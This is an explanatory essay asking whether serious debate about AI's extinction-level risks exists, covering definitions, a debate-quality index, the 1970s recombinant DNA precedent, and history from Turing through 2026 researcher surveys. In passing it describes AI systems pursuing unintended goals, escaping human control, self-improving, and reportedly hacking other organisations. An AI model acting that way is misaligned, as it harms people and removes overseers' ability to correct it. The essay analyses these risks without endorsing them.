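# Is there already serious debate about AI's most severe risks?

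## What is being claimed, and what would count as serious debate?

The severe risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are the worst outcomes that researchers think it might cause: human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass deaths. "Existential risk" is a narrower term that covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, but not disasters from which humanity could recover. Experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are and how soon they could come, as Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

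People disagree about how much attention AI's risks receive, as well as about the risks themselves. Since at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and colleagues made the complaint in an article, scientists and campaigners have said that leading thinkers are not seriously weighing what AI might do. In June 2025 Pete Buttigieg, a former US transportation secretary, wrote in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* that Americans, and politicians above all, were "still profoundly underreacting". He called the physical dangers enormous but mentioned them only in passing, and spent most of the essay on work, wealth and power. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, likened the essay to recent pieces by Senator Chris Murphy and by the founders of the news site Axios. The same issue described members of Congress questioning witnesses about superintelligence,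 so some evidence against Buttigieg's complaint appeared the same week he made it.

The September 2026 version came from inside the industry. According to Veiga, two former safety researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly that the existential threats were getting too little attention. Veiga names only Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and who described the job as research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), not safety. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Coxon's posts at length. Coxon wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In Coxon's view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes well and raced ahead anyway.

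Buttigieg was complaining about politicians and Coxon about the staff of two companies, so proof that one group is thinking hard about extinction would not show that the other is.

### Terms and routes to disaster

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some of their staff do AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The disasters these researchers worry about mostly start with misalignment or misuse, and a race between developers makes both more likely.

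Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a strong one it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut the system down. The usual fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. The fear is greatest if superintelligence arrives quickly through recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Evan Hubinger, a science lead at Anthropic, rates the risk from present models as low but worries about that sequence. In an early sign of trouble, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations, though observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. The 2026 International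 AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, found some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

A criminal group or a hostile state could misuse even an obedient model to design and spread a lethal pathogen, or to cut off the food, power and communications that a society depends on. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, for surveillance and for research that could have led to biological weapons.

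An uncontrolled race is different because it gives developers a reason to build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the systems first. Marks added that many developers badly want to slow down. One way to do so is pacing, in which developers or governments deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities, without stopping development, so that safeguards can keep up.

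### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that leading thinkers are not taking all this seriously may mean that no serious debate exists. Coxon's remark about OpenAI comes close to saying this about many of the people there. More often the speaker means that a debate exists but is too small or too poor for the stakes. Buttigieg's essay is an example, since it ends by asking for a conversation with "much more depth" than politics had so far produced. Others mean that the debate exists, and may even be good, but changes nothing. Coxon makes this complaint about Anthropic. A commentary that TheWrap ran the same week makes a similar complaint, finding the argument over whether AI will kill everyone less relevant than why it is taking so long for anyone to act.

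Each claim requires different evidence. A few good examples are enough to refute the claim that no debate exists. To show that the debate is too small or too poor, a critic has to say how many researchers, how much money, and what quality of argument would be enough. To show that the debate changes nothing, the critic has to check whether any company has delayed a model or any legislature has passed a law because of it.

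Suppose a defender of the status quo cites fifty careful papers on human extinction. The papers prove that a debate exists, but not that fifty is enough for a technology that might kill everyone, or that any lab trained a model differently after its staff read them. Much of the public argument confuses these three claims. One side says there is too little debate, and the other answers that there is some. Or a campaigner says nobody is discussing the danger, hears of several people who are, and then says nobody has done anything about it, as though that had been the original complaint.

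### Three tests of serious debate

Debate is serious when people weigh the risks against the benefits, when they propose remedies, and when others criticise those remedies. No single author has to do all three, because the tests apply to the whole exchange, which may last years and involve many people.

To pass the weighing test, an author has to consider both what AI might destroy and what people would lose by holding it back, and give reasons for the balance. A work that covers only benefits, such as cures and economic growth, fails, as does one that covers only catastrophes. The conclusion can go either way. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. An author who gives reasons for that view is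 taking part in serious debate as fully as someone who expects extinction.

A remedy is something a named party could do, described precisely enough for others to tell later whether it was done. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026, clearly meets this definition. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. "Society must wake up" does not meet the definition. Forlini (2026) raised this objection to Coxon in the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, asking what people are supposed to do about it. Coxon had urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", which is a start, but a reader could not tell which conditions would be good enough.

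Criticism counts as serious debate when someone other than the proposer addresses a remedy's actual terms and gives a reason to think it would fail, cost too much, or do harm of its own. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Sanders and Casar bill a "profound mistake", arguing that China would not stop when the United States did, so a ban would give away an economic and military lead and leave the danger in place. This argument counts even if it is wrong, because it concerns how the bill would work and supporters can answer it. Doubting a proposer's motives or merely applauding the proposal does not count.

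### How political scientists score a debate

Political scientists face a similar problem when they assess the quality of a parliamentary debate. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index for this purpose. Its standards come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences, and that people find such norms by giving and criticising reasons. Coders score each speech on seven indicators, considering only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what decision should or should not be made. Four of the indicators matter most here.

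| Indicator | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Justification | 0: the speaker gives no reason for the demand | 3: the speaker gives at least two complete reasons |
| Counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker sticks to a position | 2: the speaker offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

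The other three cover appeals to the common good, respect for the groups that a policy would help, and respect for other people's demands.

Two of the index's creators separately coded 56 speeches from a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. One MP asked ministers to keep supporting a scheme for women in Wales but gave no reason, so the speech scored 0 for justification. Another MP's speech scored 2 because it connected a policy to a result, arguing that separate taxation for men and women helps abused women find the courage to leave home.

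The index makes the three tests stricter when applied to arguments about AI. An author who says that AI will do more good than harm, and supports this only with a list of impressive uses, gets a 1 for justification, because the list only illustrates the claim. The author would still have to explain why those uses outweigh a chance of extinction. A critic who mentions a proposal only to sneer at it gets a 1 for counterarguments, barely more than for ignoring it. A proposal that belongs to another agenda, such as a copyright scheme offered in response to worries about loss of control, gets only a 1 for constructive politics, however good it is.

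The index is stricter than the tests need to be on one point. All 56 speeches in the Commons example scored 0 for constructive politics, because nobody conceded anything in five hours. Compromise is valuable in a legislature, but people can examine each other's proposals closely and still disagree. The tests require people to engage with a remedy, but not to agree about it.

The index has limits that carry over to the tests. It gives scores but no pass mark, and Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has never settled on thresholds for high and low quality. It also leaves out sincerity, which Habermas thought essential, because coders cannot observe what a speaker privately believes. That gap matters for AI, where Coxon says executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, the public record understates how worried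 they are. Steenbergen and colleagues also treat quality and effect as separate questions. They declined to assume that better debate produces better decisions, and said that researchers should investigate the link. The method is still current. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) keeps the same four levels for counterarguments in a codebook for computer-assisted scoring.

Some of the best-known evidence of concern therefore does little to show whether there is serious debate. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat preventing human extinction by AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement makes a demand but gives no reason for it, so a coder would score it 0 for justification. Many people in the field also state their P(doom), the probability they put on AI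 causing an existential catastrophe. Coxon's figure for extinction within a decade is 10%, and Hubinger's is above 10%. A bare number contains no demand, so the coders would have nothing to score. Hubinger did add a reason, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but this explains the worry without offering a remedy. Headlines mostly report that a warning was given. All of this is good evidence that people are worried, and it may well start a debate, but the weighing and criticism that serious debate requires have to come from other sources.

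### A worked example: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists had a debate of this kind after they learned, in the early 1970s, to join DNA from different species and grow the result, recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The debate was about whether *E. coli* given genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumour virus, might escape and spread them.

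In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

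That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, a number of lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed only lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. Low-risk work added safety cabinets and restricted access. Moderate-risk work called for gloves, negative air pressure and host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory. High-risk work called for air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of all waste. The statement described a few experiments as too dangerous for any facility of the day, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

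The biologists meet the standard of weighing risks against benefits. The 1974 signatories conceded that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that their request would delay or even end some worthwhile experiments. At Asilomar, the organisers weighed the promise of the techniques against their hazards, while admitting that the techniques had no practical application yet and that they could barely estimate the hazards.

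They easily meet the test for remedies. In 1976 the NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines with four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. Anyone could check whether a laboratory had an air lock. The middle biological grade called for bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines also included a procedure for amending them.

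At Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg opposed both the pause and any declaration. Outside the meeting, some scientists thought ending the pause was a blunder. The most searching criticism came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the dispute in detail. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings and asked why such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country rather than in a remote P4 laboratory. The city council stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board, whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

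The board reported in January 1977. It did not reject the research. It did reject the idea that scientists alone should weigh the risks and benefits, and it recommended restrictions beyond those of the NIH, along with health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council then banned P4 work and made the NIH guidelines binding in the city. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city was forbidding experiments that the NIH allowed. So the remedies met critics who thought them too strict and critics who thought them too lax, and the criticism changed the rules. (The National Library of Medicine's history says that no local controls became law in the 1970s. The Cambridge ordinance shows otherwise.)

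The debate had visible effects. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two organisers of Asilomar, reports that scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause. But the NIH paid for the great majority of the research and could withhold its money. Private companies took no such grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, and today's frontier labs are private companies. The comparison is useful for showing what serious debate looks like, but it is weak evidence that AI developers would comply with a similar request.

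The hazards turned out to be small. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health, and regulators had lifted the rules on most of the work. The debate of 1975 was still serious, because people have to judge a risk with what they know at the time.

Critics did find a good deal missing. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the Asilomar participants that no one should make such decisions without the public. Nobody from the group attended, and one member thought a lone left-winger among 150 scientists would have been walking into a set-up. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that most molecular biologists took no part in the arguments either. The small number of people debating AI therefore need not mean that the debate isn't serious.

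The ethics of altering human beings was also missing, although *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press had been discussing "human genetic engineering" for years. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications seemed remote.

The most serious omission was biological weapons. Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting was not designed to address that use. One working group wanted the final statement to call for an international treaty against any military use, but the organisers left that out. Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available, and the meeting adopted it with few dissenters. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union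 had by then begun a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

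## Was the claim true when scientists first made it?

In the best-known early version of the complaint, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in The Independent that "little serious research" was going on outside four non-profit institutes: the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Hawking's other two co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

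The scientists said that too few people were thinking about the problem, not that nobody was. They compared AI to aliens announcing that they would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would respond by just promising to leave the lights on, the scientists wrote, but people were treating AI more or less that way. They described possible benefits, such as an end to war, disease and poverty, and the danger that nobody could control the technology. They proposed no remedy and ended by telling readers to ask themselves what they could do.

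The authors had a reason to want the field to grow. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, Hawking and Russell advised it, and Russell also advised the Cambridge centre. But they also knew who worked in the field.

### Warnings with few replies, 1951 to 2007

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told a BBC radio audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The programme followed each talk with a panel discussion that regularly included the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, in which he considered a possible remedy, that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

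I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Later writers more often cite Good (1966), usually with the date 1965. In that paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, he argued, such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

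In a 1970 paper, Good proposed an association to discuss what superintelligent machines would mean. Apparently nothing came of the idea, and nobody cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience in 2000 with an article in Wired magazine. He argued that people should give up some lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the results could be too dangerous. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded the same year. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

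For most of this period, even the strong form of the complaint, that no serious debate existed, would have been fair. Eminent people issued warnings years apart, but very few others tested the arguments or worked on remedies.

### The experts look and are not alarmed, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. One subgroup considered long-term concerns and control, another considered nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third considered ethics and law.

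The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting there. The co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), said in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two meetings were otherwise different, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had advanced gradually and somewhat disappointingly.

The members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on practical, shorter-term problems. But they agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

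The panel is the best evidence that leading AI researchers had considered the matter and decided it was not pressing. Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives very little of their reasoning. It mentions sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with outsiders but doesn't explain that rationale, and the closest it comes to an argument is the remark about slow progress. Not everyone was comfortable. David McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, thought that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and that this would be very dangerous. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), six members presented highlights at a one-hour conference session that July. When the interim report appeared in August, the panel had not yet issued a final one.

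Some years later, in the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency" because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Selman added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last learning to see and hear. Researchers still had no consensus on what to do. Selman doubted that they could copy the biologists, who could physically contain their experiments, because something like face recognition is much harder to restrict. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

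This evidence supports what Hawking and colleagues wrote in 2014. Some serious work existed, including papers by AI researchers outside the four institutes, but "little" was a fair description.

### Bostrom's book

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014, giving critics a long, connected argument to attack. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that earlier writing on the subject was mostly conference papers, broad edited volumes and books by journalists.

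Bostrom's case rests largely on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and better technology. If both are right, a superintelligence can be dangerous without hating people, simply because its goal was carelessly chosen and people are in its way. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is instructed to keep people safe and happy, and so entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

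Bostrom also expressed Good's explosion as a simple equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At a "crossover point", the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. If it then supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear. If it rises faster, growth slows down.

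Much of the early criticism concerned which of these cases is realistic. Brundage collects several examples:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is "no one place to improve it", and one project could not plausibly race ahead of the rest of the world.
- Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. This casts doubt on what would happen at the crossover point.
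- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise steeply.

Others disputed different parts of the argument. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, denied that making an AI behave ethically is an especially difficult problem. A supporter of Bostrom replied point by point in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, accepting most of Davis's summary of the book but disputing his criticisms. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction makes it sound as though researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that would explode once there was enough of it.

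Brundage himself judged the book favourably, with reservations. He accepted that Bostrom had refuted the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore AI's future risks for now. He pointed out that the safety problem may take decades to solve, so the case for starting early does not depend on superintelligence being near. He also credited Bostrom with showing why obvious safeguards, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, could fail. But he thought the book had not settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and that none of its better solutions was detailed enough to build.

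Brundage was more critical of the chapters about society. Bostrom proposed that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but thought Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to choose or how to change their pace. Bostrom also wanted rival AI projects to collaborate, but didn't explain how to bring that about in a competitive market.

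Serious debate had begun by 2015. Bostrom had weighed AI's great benefits against its great dangers, examined possible remedies and criticized many of them, and outsiders had criticized Bostrom. But the remedies for society were weak, and few people were taking part in the debate.

### The open letter and the sceptics, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers together in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter, which it published on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first. The four-paragraph letter praised AI's potential, then asked for research on avoiding its pitfalls. Tegmark hoped to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Etzioni, who felt one-sided coverage was damaging the field's reputation.

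The detail was in a twelve-page research agenda by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. It divided the work into four questions:

| Area | Question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | Can others interfere with the system? |
| Control | If I built the system wrong, can I fix it? |

The agenda's section on control raised the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence, and concluded that existing tools such as simple utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) could not prevent this. Elon Musk soon gave $10 million for this kind of research, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

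Eighteen days after the letter became public, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) concluded that the people who knew most about AI saw superintelligence as a low priority. The magazine had questioned Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and the founders of Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested, and it reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. Yet Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, found Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni among the letter's signatories, and the founders of Vicarious had signed too. They could consistently support some research and reject the panic, but the article gave readers little sign of that support.

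The sceptics' main argument was that intelligence does not imply autonomy. LeCun distinguished the two, and Naam (2015), in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, quoted Etzioni's complaint that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system can be very good at answering questions without wanting anything. This is a fair objection to films in which robots become conscious and turn hostile. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who also separates intelligence from goals and worries about the goals that people will give to machines. LeCun said elsewhere that even a remote risk called for precautions and for ethics panels like those that biologists had set up, although he thought there was plenty of time.

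The Popular Science article is poor evidence against Hawking and colleagues. They had said that experts were doing little about the problem, and several experts in the article explained why they did not think it urgent.

### What did the AI fellows believe? The dispute of 2016

In September 2016 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who really know about AI consider it a threat to humanity. His evidence was a poll of AAAI fellows, researchers whom the association honours for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent 193 fellows an anonymous one-question survey in March. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty replied, or 41%.

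| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell pointed out that the poll was about when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself, and was startled to find this used as evidence that he saw no threat. They added that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. In Bostrom's own survey of leading researchers, they said, more than half put the chance of a bad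 or catastrophic outcome at 15% or higher.

They were right about the flaw. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years may fear it or welcome it, and would give the poll the same answer either way. The poll also doesn't cover the views of the 113 fellows who didn't reply. Its results do suggest that few of those who replied saw an emergency, which was part of Etzioni's point.

Etzioni had also complained that pessimists ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns isn't forgetting about cheap electricity. They recalled that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confident denials, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

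In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. In a separate interview with Inverse, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. So the two sides differed mainly over how soon to start work. They discussed the evidence seriously, but their argument was largely about whether experts were worried. Neither side said how much work would be enough or proposed a specific remedy that anyone could criticise.

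In 2017, a critic could still reasonably say that the debate was too small. A 2016 study panel convened by Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". In *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality* (2017), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described a community of people studying AI's risks that was only "starting to take shape". He doubted that human-level AI would come soon and reported that most AI researchers were reluctant to speculate about it, but he thought that those who worried deserved a place in the discussion.

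### The extinction statement of May 2023

By 2023 leaders of the AI industry shared the worry. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction published on 30 May, had signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Russell, Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu and several professors from Chinese universities. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, who worked at Meta, had not signed either.

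Some signatories had changed their views considerably. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, both signed. In January 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* introduced an interview with Bengio by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood computer science. Bengio signed seven years later, and his name was second on the list.

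The center kept the statement short because its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* (2023) reported that Hendrycks also called it a "coming out" for people who had expressed their concerns only in private. According to the statement's introduction, people found such worries hard to voice, and the center wanted to open up discussion and show the signatories how many others agreed with them.

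The statement gained agreement by leaving out detail. It fails the test of weighing because it mentions neither the benefits of AI nor what people would lose by slowing it down. It also fails the test of remedies. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the signatories did not say what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Critics therefore had no remedy to examine, and some questioned motives instead. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Those harms deserve attention, but the accusation does not show that the larger risk is unreal.

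Fuller arguments were available by then. DW summarised an essay in which Bengio explained how an AI might come to act against human interests: a malicious person could instruct it to, its designers could specify a goal badly, it could adopt harmful subgoals, or competition could favour selfish systems. Bengio recommended more safety research and, for the time being, a ban on AI systems that pursue goals in the real world. Anyone could check whether a developer was obeying such a ban, or argue that it would cost too much.

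Leading thinkers were already seriously debating AI's worst risks in May 2023. It was still reasonable to call the debate too small, since many of the signatories had only recently begun to speak in public. There was an even stronger case that the debate had changed nothing. By the end of May, the labs had not begun the six-month pause in their largest training runs requested in an open letter that March. Governments would not hold their first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, until November.

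## Do AI researchers take the severe risks seriously, and how many work on them?

The extinction statement of May 2023 lists only people who chose to sign it, so it is a poor guide to what thousands of other researchers thought. Five months later, Katja Grace asked a much wider group of researchers about the risk of extinction.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% did. The paper came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, two years after the survey.

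Nearly everyone answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, they assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each answering one of three randomly assigned versions of the question.

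| Question | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run result of machines that outdo humans at everything is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

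The 5% in these results includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power, so newspapers oversimplified a little when they reported it as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and suspects that the fraction is low.

Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many of the pessimists also saw a real chance of an extremely good future. When asked to what extent concerns about AI's future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

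Earlier surveys produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 linguists in the 2022 survey's target population took part.

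### The 2024 survey in which 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London appear to contradict all this in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They think surveys that ask for probabilities hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024 they emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

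One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per reply. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team calls its result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

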